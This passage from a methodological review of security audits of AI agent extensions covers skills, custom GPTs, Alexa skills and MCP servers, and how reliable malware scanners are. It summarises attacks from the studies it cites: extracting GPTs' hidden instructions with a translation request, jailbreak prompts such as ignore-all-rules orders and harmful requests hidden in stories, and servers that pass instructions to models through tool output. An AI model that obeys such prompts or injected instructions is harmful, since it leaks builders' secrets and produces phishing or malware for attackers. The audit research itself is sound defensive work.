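Reviewers who read a skill's files can find an attack that a sandbox would not have triggered, but reading does not show that the attack works. Some cases also depend on a file that the skill downloads later, which reviewers may not be able to obtain. The team did not report checking a sample of the 149,488 skills that MalSkills left unflagged, so we cannot tell from the 400 confirmed cases how many others the tool missed.

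### Cost, coverage and strength of evidence

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed for a language model to check a skill. A small model first processes the whole skill, and the program measures which passages get most of its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text affects the model's processing. A larger model then reads only the top five passages. The researchers reasoned that a harmful instruction has to attract an agent's attention to work.

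They estimated that scanning 134,934 skills this way cost $34 in fees for the larger model, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full. The cheaper method also flagged 109 of the 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, while full reading flagged 81. The researchers think a harmful line is easier to overlook among pages of harmless documentation. But the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the cheaper method caught 11.

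The human review shows that a confirmed total can depend heavily on how disagreements are settled. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools that did not attack their user, and 27 were false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute. The reported precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. The 131 malicious skills make up 36% of all 359, and the share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious. A third reviewer with a deciding vote, as in the MalSkills study, would have produced a different total.

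| Study | Coverage | What supports a confirmed finding | Flags upheld | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills scanned | Hand labels for a sample | 52 of 60 in the sample | Two person-months to label 500 skills |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills scanned, 4,287 run | Observed behaviour and two reviewers' agreement | 157 of 762 | 72 hours on a 64-core server |
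| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers scanned, 100 checked | A person reproduced the effect | 124 of 150 in the sample | About $631 to match tools to their code |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills scanned | Two reviewers' reading, with a third to decide | 400 of 620 | Not stated |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills scanned | Two reviewers' reading and agreement | 131 of 359 | $34 in model fees |

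The detectors can't be ranked by the share of their flags that were upheld, because the studies used different standards. Liu, Wang and colleagues upheld a flag for any vulnerability, including careless mistakes, while Liu, Chen and colleagues required deliberate abuse. Flagging a skill that contained only a careless mistake would therefore count as a success in the first study and a false alarm in the second.

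The costs in the table mostly leave out the final reviewers' time, which is probably the largest expense. If two people each spend 15 minutes on a skill, reviewing 762 skills takes 381 hours and reviewing 359 takes about 180. Etteib and colleagues saved about $42 in model fees by not reading every skill in full, while removing 100 false alarms before the final review would save about 50 hours of reviewers' time.

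## Testing extensions that run on remote servers

Auditors can search, read or run an agent skill because its files are on their own computer. Voice skills, the outside services behind custom GPTs and remote MCP servers run on machines that their operators control, so auditors usually cannot see what happens to data once it reaches the server. Auditors can still collect these extensions' public listings and privacy policies, converse with them, record the messages that pass through their own browser, and send test requests to the server.

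An operator can also change the server's code after a test, or make the server respond differently to a test account than to other users. A clean result therefore applies only to the requests the auditor sent, at the time they were sent.

### Talking to voice skills

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collected the listings of 90,194 distinct Alexa skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. The listings gave each skill's name and the permissions it requested, but only about 24% linked to a privacy policy.

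A skill that needs a phone number can request it through Amazon's permission system, which asks the user to approve access and requires the developer to link a privacy policy. A skill can avoid both steps by asking for the number aloud. To find skills that did this, the researchers flagged 1,482 candidates with a text search, narrowed them to 358 by reading their descriptions, and tried to talk to each one.

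| Result | Skills |
|---|---|
| Asked for personal data aloud | 166 |
| Asked for it in another way | 3 |
| Did not ask for it | 52 |
| Started but did not work | 113 |
| No longer in the store | 24 |

The 166 skills are 46% of the 358 the team tried and 75% of the 221 that worked. The other 137 may have asked for data when they still worked, so the true number among the 358 is between 166 and 303. Unlike these skills, a broken agent skill would still have files that an auditor could read. The text search would also miss any skill whose description did not hint at the data it wanted.

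### Submitting test skills to measure vetting

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) measured how well stores vet skills by submitting some that deliberately broke the platforms' rules. Talking to listed skills does not show this, because outsiders never see the skills a store rejects.

Lentzsch and colleagues used the same method to look for specific gaps in Amazon's review process. They opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies and published skills as "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings". Amazon stopped them only when they tried "Philips", which suggested that the check depended on which employee reviewed the skill.

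They also tested how an attacker could exploit being able to change a skill's server after approval. Amazon reviews any change to the kinds of request a skill can recognize, but not changes to the server's replies. The team submitted a trip planner that could recognize a phone number but never asked for one. After Amazon approved it, they changed the server so that the skill offered to text the itinerary and asked for the user's number.

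Tests like these can estimate what share of rule-breaking skills a store's vetting catches. If a store approved 20 out of 20 rule-breaking test skills, an auditor could be 95% confident that it catches less than about 14% of similar ones. This would not show how many dangerous skills the store contains, because that also depends on how many people submit them.

The method involves deceiving a company's reviewers and putting a potentially harmful skill where strangers can use it. Lentzsch and colleagues collected no user data, removed skills that could invade privacy as soon as they passed review, and reported their findings to Amazon. Amazon confirmed some of the problems and said it was working on countermeasures, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum.

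One of their experiments needed skills to stay in the store for weeks. The team published two skills with the same spoken name, and Alexa opened the one that asked users what country they lived in. Twelve volunteers then posted ratings and reviews of the other skill to see whether Alexa would switch to it, but it did not. The team had picked a name that no other skill used, so few strangers are likely to have opened either skill by accident, but anyone could read the solicited reviews. Fass and colleagues ran less risk by keeping their test browser extension unlisted.

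### Searching the GPT Store for misuse

Work on ChatGPT's original plugins began by mapping possible attacks. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) reports that Iqbal and colleagues built a framework for evaluating plugins and identified weak points in how ChatGPT called them and how users authorised them. Such a framework helps an auditor decide what to test, but it does not measure how common vulnerabilities are.

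OpenAI's GPT Store had no full list of custom GPTs and showed only about 200 on its home page. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, found eight unofficial catalogues whose claimed totals ranged from 10,000 to 798,000 GPTs. One advertised 507,000 but had only 323,000 in its categories.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead used the store's own search, looking up 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collecting 755,297 GPTs. OpenAI had said users had created more than three million, but many of those were probably private. Searching in English may also have missed GPTs in other languages.

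Only a GPT's builder can see its instructions, so the team had a language model, GPT-4o mini, read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions and score it for 11 kinds of forbidden use, such as fraud and malware. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs with high scores. They agreed that 2,051 of these, or 0.27% of the whole collection, broke OpenAI's rules.

This figure mostly counts GPTs that openly advertise a forbidden use, many of which pose little danger to their users. The 2,051 include sports betting advisers and tools that rewrite AI-generated text to fool detectors. One builder produced 97 of these rewriting tools in four hours. The team chose its cutoff score using 459 hand-labelled GPTs, and the cutoff caught 83% of the misused ones. But all 459 had scored at least 0.5 out of 1, so the team could not tell from them how many misused GPTs scored lower. Shen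 and colleagues note that Su's team reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight misused, a rate three times as high, although the two teams may have defined misuse differently.

Shen and colleagues checked 26,275 web domains connected with the GPTs to find builders who hid their intentions. At least four security companies had labelled each of 50 domains malicious, and these domains appeared on 446 GPTs. One builder had published 21 GPTs with a link that looked clean but redirected to a phishing site. Many of these GPTs promised easy profits. The evidence is weaker against another builder, who had 80 GPTs on ordinary subjects and a personal website labelled as malware. The website might have been hacked, and the GPTs might have been harmless.

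Conversations with the GPTs would have provided better evidence, but OpenAI limited each account to 40 prompts every three hours. The team estimated that sending one prompt to every GPT would take four to six years. That estimate seems to assume a single account, since the team's four accounts, running continuously, could have finished in about 19 months. The team talked only to 1,314 of the GPTs it had already judged misused.

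An auditor with so few prompts could start with the most popular GPTs. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 6,233 medical GPTs and found that 86% had fewer than 100 conversations, so testing the other 14% would cover most conversations.

### Where custom GPTs send data

*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 91 of the 500 most popular GPTs (18%) connected to outside services. The share was about 2.6% among the ordinary GPTs that Shen's team collected, so a store-wide average understates how often a typical user encounters these connections.

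OpenAI required a privacy policy for each outside service. Yan and colleagues found 109 service domains, of which 92 had a working policy link. Some of the other links were broken, and one was an unedited placeholder. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) compared policies with the data that services requested and found that only 5.8% of services clearly disclosed what they collected. These gaps show poor disclosure but don't show that anyone misused the data.

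In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether GPTs needed the data they collected. They extracted the hidden instructions of 98.8% of 10,000 GPTs, using requests such as "translate your instruction into French", then compared each GPT's purpose with the data its outside services requested. Of the 1,568 GPTs with such services, 738 (47%) collected users' queries, but only 8 (0.5%) collected personal details they did not need. The 47% is a poor measure of abuse because some services, such as search, have to receive the query.

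The teams set themselves different limits when collecting this evidence. Wei and colleagues used the attack they were warning about to obtain instructions that some builders had tried to keep private. Yan and colleagues simulated mouse clicks to get around OpenAI's defences against bots. Lentzsch's team followed Amazon's published rules for crawlers and paused whenever the site showed a robot check. Shen and colleagues kept to OpenAI's query limits, obtained approval from an ethics board and deleted their chats after each session.

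### When the weakness belongs to the model

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPTs would comply with seven malicious prompts. One asked for a phishing email that imitated a bank, and another hid a request for bomb-making instructions inside a nostalgic story. The paper reported that over 95% of GPTs lacked adequate protection.

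The paper describes a sample of 14,904 GPTs, but its counts by category add up to only about 4,650, and its overall percentages match that smaller number. In two of the nine categories, the team tested only 200 GPTs per category, half of which were the most popular ones.

Failure rates varied by category. For example, 88% of programming GPTs wrote code that records a victim's keystrokes, compared with 39% of image generators. This may only mean that programming GPTs are better at writing code. Popularity made less difference. The phishing prompt worked on over 90% of GPTs at every level of popularity.

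The team also sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models without any customisation.

| Test | Custom GPTs that failed | OpenAI models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a story | 96.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Revealing hidden instructions | 92.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Phishing email | 91.2% | 0 of 8 |
| Message to trick someone into a fake login | 80.1% | 0 of 8 |
| Code that records keystrokes | 69.5% | 2 of 8 |
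| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Order to ignore all rules | 6.0% | 1 of 8 |

The 96.5% in the first row probably reflects the underlying model more than the GPTs built on it. ChatGPT-4 failed the same test without customisation, and the GPTs that named their model named ChatGPT-4 or a variant of it. A GPT with nothing added but a name and a picture would therefore have counted as vulnerable.

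The phishing result could mean that customisation weakens a model's safeguards, since no uncustomised model wrote the email. But the paper reports only one pass or fail for each model, and the GPTs may have run on different versions from those tested. In the last row, ChatGPT-4 obeyed the order to ignore all rules but only 6% of GPTs did, which is hard to explain if most of them ran on the same model. The second row has no useful comparison, because an uncustomised model has no builder's instructions to reveal.

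A better control would be a blank custom GPT, with no instructions or files, running on the same model. Suppose an auditor sends it the phishing prompt 50 times and it writes the email 45 times (90%). If published GPTs do so 91% of the time, customisation adds about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison in one case, asking a custom GPT and the ordinary GPT-4o how to cross a border illegally. Only the custom GPT answered. They then extracted its instructions and found a well-known text for bypassing safeguards, which is strong evidence that the builder was responsible for the answer.

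These tests also measure a different danger than audits of malicious skills do. Their attacker is the user, who could use another model instead, whereas a malicious skill harms the user who installs it.

All these figures describe the GPT Store in 2024 and early 2025. They do not apply to OpenAI's current plugin directory, which has different vetting and lists other kinds of extensions.

### Probing live MCP servers

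Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. He gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including MCP catalogues, code and package registries, services that scan the whole internet, and public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. He then sent each address the protocol's standard opening message and counted it as a confirmed server if it replied with a protocol version and a list of capabilities.

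Padilla ran the search four times in July 2026. In the most productive run, 464 of 3,948 addresses (12%) answered as MCP servers. Together, the runs found 640 distinct servers, and he tested 414 of them. The rest rejected the test messages, sent malformed replies or had gone offline.

The tests included the following probes:

- Commands hidden in the text sent to a tool, to see whether the server would run them.
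- File paths in place of page markers, to see whether the server would open private files.
- Internal web addresses, to see whether the server would contact machines that outsiders cannot reach.
- Two requests for the list of tools, 30 seconds apart, to see whether the descriptions changed without notice.
- Deliberately broken messages, to see whether the error replies revealed internal details.

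| Problem flagged | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth login | 380 | 91.8% |
| Mishandled broken messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Manipulated or changing tool descriptions | 47 | 11.4% |
| Ran injected commands or database queries | 38 | 9.2% |
| Accepted input that broke the tool's stated format | 31 | 7.5% |
| Contacted internal addresses | 29 | 7.0% |
| Allowed access through altered file paths or addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
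| Passed instructions to the model through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed passwords or access tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Showed signs of risky dependencies | 14 | 3.4% |

The 91.8% in the first row is the share of servers without OAuth, one common way to control access. Padilla sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated", but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. In the one run where he counted servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

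Even 23% may be too high for remote servers in general, because the 464 excluded any server that required a login before answering the opening message. If 500 of the unconfirmed addresses in that run were MCP servers of this kind, the share would fall to 11%.

The other rows count flags from automated tests whose error rates Padilla did not measure. He checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. This count cannot be converted into a share of servers affected, because a server can have several flaws and the same faulty code can run on more than one server.

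The evidence also varied in strength. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch an internal address that can hold cloud credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. Padilla took this as proof that the server could reach the credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed attempt can also be slow.

Padilla also counted 687 tools (not servers) that appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. He identified them largely from their names and descriptions, so some may run only in a sandbox.

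### Reachable servers and published code

Source-code audits and live tests examine overlapping but different groups of MCP servers. Live tests can include servers whose code is private, but they miss published servers that nobody runs or that run only on a user's own machine, where an outsider cannot reach them over the internet. A published project that runs at 50 addresses would count once in a code audit and 50 times in a live test.

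The same code can be safe on one server and unsafe on another, because each operator chooses the version, passwords and network settings. A live test can detect these differences, but it can't show what the code would do in situations the auditor did not try.

Padilla's 640 servers are about 3% of the 21,000 that an internet scan had detected in May 2026. His sample favours servers that were easy to find, were online in July and accepted requests from strangers. More than 40% of the servers in his third run had disappeared by the next one, three days later, so even a complete list would soon be out of date. He describes a larger live study by Zhou and colleagues, which covered 7,973 servers but checked only authentication.

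### The limits of testing other people's servers

Padilla justifies testing the servers because anyone could reach them without logging in. But he argues that common software makes servers public by default, which means many operators may not have known that theirs were exposed. Leaving a server open is therefore weak evidence that its operator consented to testing.

He limited the load on servers by skipping tests designed to overwhelm them and opening at most three connections at a time on shared hosting platforms. He also tried to avoid real data. To test one document database, he sent a query that would return extra records if the flaw existed, then looked only at the size of the reply. He did not keep the records, but the server still had to send them.

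Unexpected side effects are harder to avoid. Padilla's software sent test input to every tool a server offered, and he says the tests did not alter the servers. An auditor cannot always tell in advance whether a test will change something, because a tool called "submit" might only check a form or might email a customer. Where the code is public, it would be safer to try risky requests on a private copy, then send the live server only the requests needed to check its settings.

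Padilla reported all 68 vulnerabilities, privately where he could, and gave developers 90 days to fix them before publishing details. When he could not find a private contact, he posted an issue on the project's code page. Such issues are usually public, so attackers might have learned of a flaw before the server's operator did. By the time of the paper, 19 of the vulnerabilities were public and 49 were still under embargo.

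## Checking how often the detector is wrong

Padilla counted the servers his tests flagged but did not measure how often the tests were wrong. Measuring this requires a reference set, which is a sample of extensions that people have labelled without relying on the detector. Comparing the detector's results with these labels gives its precision, recall and specificity.

### Building a reference set

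Auditors have to sample unflagged extensions as well as flagged ones, because reading only flagged extensions lets them estimate the detector's precision but not how many malicious extensions it missed. They often sample the two groups at different rates, so they must weight each result by the number of extensions it represents.

Suppose a detector flags 135 of a registry's 1,000 extensions. An auditor reads 100 flagged extensions and finds 30 malicious, then reads 100 unflagged ones and finds one. Each flagged extension in the sample represents 1.35 in the registry, and each unflagged one represents 8.65. The detector's estimated recall (the share of malicious extensions it flags) is therefore 40.5 out of 49.15, or 82%. Without the weights, it would be 30 out of 31, or 97%. When malware is rare, auditors need a large unflagged sample because one finding can change the estimate substantially.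 In this example, finding two malicious extensions in the unflagged sample would have lowered the weighted recall to 70%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%.

Raters should not see the detector's output, because people who know that a scanner flagged a file may look harder for reasons to agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues hid their scanner's results for this reason.

Two people should label each extension separately, and the auditors should report how often the labels matched before any discussion. Discussion usually produces an agreed label for every case, which hides how hard the cases were and whether one rater tended to defer to the other. Guo, Jia and colleagues had two reviewers discuss each disagreement over their 703 real-world malicious skills until they settled it, but did not report how often the reviewers had disagreed.

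Raw agreement can mislead when most extensions are harmless, because two people who seldom answer "malicious" will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each call 20 of 200 skills malicious, but only 10 skills are on both lists. They agree on 180 skills, or 90%. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

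Raters also need a category for cases they cannot decide from the evidence, such as a skill that downloads a file that no longer exists. Auditors can then calculate the error rates twice, counting the undecided cases first as harmless and then as malicious. Leaving these cases out tends to make a detector look better, because they are usually the hardest.

A second review may overturn even careful reviewers' labels. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined skills that two earlier studies had labelled malicious. They called a skill malicious only if it showed intent to harm its user, and had separate categories for unclear intent and for honest but risky behaviour. They agreed that 148 of the 193 distinct skills in the collection of Guo, Jia and colleagues were malicious, but only 95 of the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed.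 They judged another 34 of the 157 benign.

This relabelling would lower the confirmed share in the audit by Liu, Chen and colleagues from 0.16% to 0.10%. The new labels are not necessarily more accurate, because Liu, Chen and colleagues had watched the skills run, and Yang and colleagues give no agreement rate for their own labels.

### How much scanners disagree

*ClawHub Security Signals* compared three scanners on 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal mainly checks files against about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser searches for dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills. Employees of the foundation behind OpenClaw and of NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, wrote the study.

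VirusTotal and the static analyser gave the same result for 87% of the skills, but their kappa was only 0.054. Each flagged fewer than 8% of skills, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Kappa also can't be high when two scanners flag at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills and VirusTotal 7.7%. Their kappa was 0.045, and it would have been only 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did.

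Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement in March 2026, with flag rates ranging from 3.79% to 41.93%. They ran Cisco's scanner and a language model, GPT-5.3, on skills from both registries, and collected the other results from the registries.

| Scanner | ClawHub skills flagged | Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | |
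| Cisco | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | | 13.76% |
| Snyk | | 7.69% |
| Socket | | 3.79% |

Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). An auditor could report either percentage from the same scans, depending on how many scanners had to flag a skill for it to count.

VirusTotal's results on ClawHub also changed over time. It flagged 4,421 of 12,213 skills (36%) in the March data and 5,225 of 65,640 (8%) at the end of May. Neither study explains the drop. The registry may have changed how it recorded VirusTotal's results, deleted many flagged skills or gained mostly harmless ones.

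### Comparing scanners with human judgement

Scanners that check for different things can disagree without any of them being wrong. *After the Party* compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement on a single question, whether a skill raised a definite concern that a person should review. The concern could be about privacy, money or other harm, and it did not have to involve malice.

To ensure the raters read the same files as the scanners, the team kept only skills whose latest version exactly matched an archived copy from March. This left 276 of 61,990 skills. The team sampled 180 of them, 80 with at least one flag and 100 with none, and two raters labelled these without seeing the scanners' output. The raters could answer "insufficient evidence", but after discussion they left no skill undecided and judged that 69 deserved a flag and 111 did not. The study does not report how often the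 raters agreed before the discussion.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

These figures are weighted to represent the 276 skills. An estimated 39% of those skills deserved a flag, which is believable for such a broad definition of concern but would be implausible as a rate of malware. About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged still deserved a flag, so all three scanners together would have missed about a third of the skills that concerned the raters. The rates may not hold for the whole registry, because skills that had not changed since March could differ from newer or frequently updated ones.

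### Mistakes or different targets

The scanners disagree partly because they check for different things. Only about 20% of the skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* came with any files besides SKILL.md, so VirusTotal often had little but instructions to examine. One skill used an existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer, as described. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while the registry rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, because the skill had sensitive access but did nothing improper with it.

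The human labels in *After the Party* help separate this explanation from plain error. A scanner built only to find malware will have low recall against a broad definition of concern, even if it detects malware perfectly. Low precision is harder to explain this way, because real malware should also have concerned the raters. But the raters found nothing concerning in about half of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged. They may have missed some malware, but they would have had to miss it very often for VirusTotal's flags to be mostly right.

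Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills to find the causes of such errors. For each false alarm, they examined up to three of the detector's stated reasons. The largest group of reasons, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data, and most of this access was routine. For example, a skill for making phone calls sent its access key to the service that had issued the key.

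Other false alarms correctly identified a different kind of problem. Reported mismatches between a skill's behaviour and its description made up 12% of the reasons. The mismatch was real in 43% of those cases, but a badly written description does not make a skill malicious.

Yang and colleagues then showed how much the definition matters by rewriting the instructions for skill-vetter, a detector that guides a coding agent through a review. Under the new instructions, the agent had to separate attacks from ordinary sensitive operations and not excuse an attack it had recognised. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on 150 benign skills fell from 66 to 9, and missed attacks among 150 malicious skills fell from 11 to 6. The model and the skills were the same, so most of the original false alarms came from the instructions. The improvement was smaller with the two other models they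 tried.

Missed attacks often had a similar cause. In between 64% and 90% of the misses by detectors that used a language model, the detector had identified the harmful behaviour but rated it too mild or dismissed it. For example, skill-vetter passed many skills that told users to run a harmful outside program, because the skills' own files contained no code. Two scanners can therefore detect the same problem and give opposite verdicts.

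### Rechecking flagged skills against their repositories

A skill that reads server passwords may look suspicious alone but ordinary inside a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore checked whether flagged skills fitted the GitHub repositories that held them. They began with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had found a serious problem. They excluded ClawHub skills, which had no linked repository, and skills in a repository's top folder. They then sampled 3,000 of the remaining pairs and copied the repositories for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with its repository, and 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

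That count depends on a narrow definition. A pair counted as suspicious only if the skill matched the repository's code and the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool. This excludes malicious skills that an attacker slipped into an honest project, because the project would look harmless. It also excludes skills unrelated to the rest of their repository. Another 121 pairs (4.2%) had a low overall score, meaning that the skill fitted its repository poorly or the project was new or little used. Including these would raise the suspicious share to between 4% and 5%.

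The model also read only part of each project: up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README, the project's introductory file, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It would miss a harmful command further down in those files or in any other file. The whole check cost about $24, so the team could have afforded to let the model read much more.

To validate the method, two researchers reviewed 20 randomly chosen flagged repositories. Two had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. At 95% confidence, up to 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. The review also cannot show whether the method recognises a malicious repository, because the reviewers found none.

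The check suggests that many flags had an innocent explanation, since about 72% of the skills at least moderately matched the subject of their repository. The 0.52% covers only skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues also warn that an attacker could build a harmless-looking repository around a malicious skill.

### How detectors perform on unfamiliar skills

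Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, measured how much worse detectors do on unfamiliar skills. They combined 13 public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They removed duplicates, excluded 34 skills that some collections labelled malicious and others benign, and did not treat a skill as benign merely because a scanner had not flagged it.

They trained three simple classifiers to recognise words or letter sequences typical of malicious skills, and scored them on a measure that gives malicious and benign skills equal weight, where 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when they divided the skills at random into training and test sets, but between 0.65 and 0.67 when they held back three whole collections for the test.

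Almost all of the drop came from false alarms. On the unfamiliar collections, the best classifier still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills (96%), but it flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62%), compared with 9% in the random test. Keeping structurally similar malicious skills out of the training data lowered its score only from 0.93 to 0.92, so near-copies explain little of the drop. The classifier had probably learned the writing conventions of each collection. Several collections contained only malicious skills, so it could easily mistake an unfamiliar style for a sign of malice. One collection produced 293 of the 340 false alarms, but the classifier also flagged 47 of the 90 benign skills from the other two.

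On the same test, ready-made scanners instead missed almost all the malicious skills. Cisco's caught 2.5% of them and flagged only 1.1% of benign skills, while SkillSpector caught no malicious ones. The scanners ran on only the main instruction text, with their language models switched off, so the versions that registries use may do better.

Xinze Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric, a detector that combines five kinds of static analysis, on 2,000 real skills presumed harmless and 266 malicious ones. Most of the malicious skills were real skills with an attack inserted. The detector reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen malicious skill scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. At the chosen cutoff, it caught 62% of the malicious skills, including 26 of the 28 built to steal data, but it missed all 11 built to damage the user's files.

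SkillsMetric then flagged 2,414 of 138,133 real skills (1.75%), and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. Nobody had labelled the whole collection, so this was not a formal test on unfamiliar data, and the scan left out the skills' scripts. Still, the result shows that a high AUC on constructed attacks is weak evidence of what a detector will flag in a real registry. The researchers call the 1.75% a lower bound on risky content, but it cannot be treated as a lower bound on malicious skills if most of the flagged skills are legitimate.

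The mix of attacks in a test set can also change which detector looks best. Guo, Jia and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated to cover many kinds of attack. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.6% of the full set and VirusTotal caught 21.6%. On the 703 real-world skills, however, VirusTotal did better, catching 87.9% to AI-Infra-Guard's 74.0%. Most of the real-world skills used fake prerequisites to deliver malware, which VirusTotal is good at finding. It caught only 9% of the 33 real-world skills that stole passwords in other ways.

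Attackers can also adapt their skills to avoid known scanners, so recall measured on existing attacks may not hold for new ones.

### Checks that depend on the detector

A reference label is of little use if it depends on the detector being tested. ClawHub's verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals* are silver labels, meaning an automated system produced them instead of human reviewers. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote 99.6% of them after receiving the results of all three scanners, including VirusTotal. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, but this is not its recall, because its flags may have led to some of those verdicts.

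Similar problems can arise when one language model judges another, even if the judge never sees the first model's answer. Suppose a detector raises 135 flags, of which 40 are correct. A second model with similar training upholds all 40, but it also upholds 70 of the 95 false alarms because it misclassifies the same harmless security tools. The detector's precision would appear to be 81% when it is really 30%. *ClawHub Security Signals* acknowledges this risk for SkillSpector, which also relies partly on a language model, so it studies disagreement between scanners and makes no claims about their accuracy. It proposes that people label a sample that includes extra disputed cases.

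The benchmark by Guo, Jia and colleagues is also partly circular. Its 4,000 benign skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. VirusTotal raised only four false alarms on them (0.1%). In *After the Party*, where people decided which skills were harmless, VirusTotal's false alarm rate was 15.5%. The two studies defined a false alarm differently, but ClawHub's screening had probably removed many skills that VirusTotal would have wrongly flagged.

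The other circular element is that the team used GPT-5.4-mini both to screen some of the generated attacks and to run two of the detectors, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner. Attacks made only of written instructions usually entered the benchmark after the model classified them as successful or as recognised and refused by the agent. This could have favoured both detectors by leaving out attacks that the model tends to miss. Any advantage was not decisive, because a scanner from the software company Sentry used a different model and had the highest recall on these attacks. Two people also checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

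### Different verdicts on the same skill

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a second scan may not match the first. Yang and colleagues ran each of four detectors three times with the same model and settings. The table shows how often a skill's verdict changed at least once, using skills from the collection of Liu, Chen and colleagues.

| Detector | Skills whose verdict changed |
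|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.3% |

These skills were unusually difficult because an earlier study had called all the benign ones malicious. Verdicts were more stable on most of the artificial test sets. Overall accuracy usually changed little between runs, since about as many new errors appeared as old ones disappeared. An auditor could therefore scan twice and flag almost the same number of skills each time, even though the two lists were quite different. Repeating the scan and recording how often it flags each skill would reveal this.

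Changing the model can affect the detection rate even more. AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% of the malicious skills in this collection with Qwen3.6, 47% with GPT-5.4 and less than 10% with DeepSeek-V4.

### Why removal is weak confirmation

A registry may remove a flagged extension as a precaution, or because it trusts the researchers who reported it. Removal therefore doesn't confirm an audit's findings, although auditors sometimes report it as if it did. Registries removed all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, including the 34 that Yang and colleagues later judged benign.

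Registries also enforce rules unrelated to user harm. ClawHub gave a malicious verdict to a browser automation skill that openly promoted ways to get around websites' bot defences. The skill did not necessarily endanger the person installing it, so counting its removal as a confirmed attack on users would confuse policy enforcement with malware.

Removal is better evidence that an extension is harmful when the registry explains its decision and investigated the extension without relying on the auditor's report. An extension that stays online isn't necessarily harmless, since the registry may not have examined it or may have no rule against what it does.

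## Turning flags into a prevalence estimate

Auditors who know how often their detector is wrong can correct its flag rate. The correction works well for common problems but fails for rare ones such as malware, which need other methods.

### Correcting the flag rate

A detector flags some extensions correctly and others by mistake. If *π* is the true prevalence, then:

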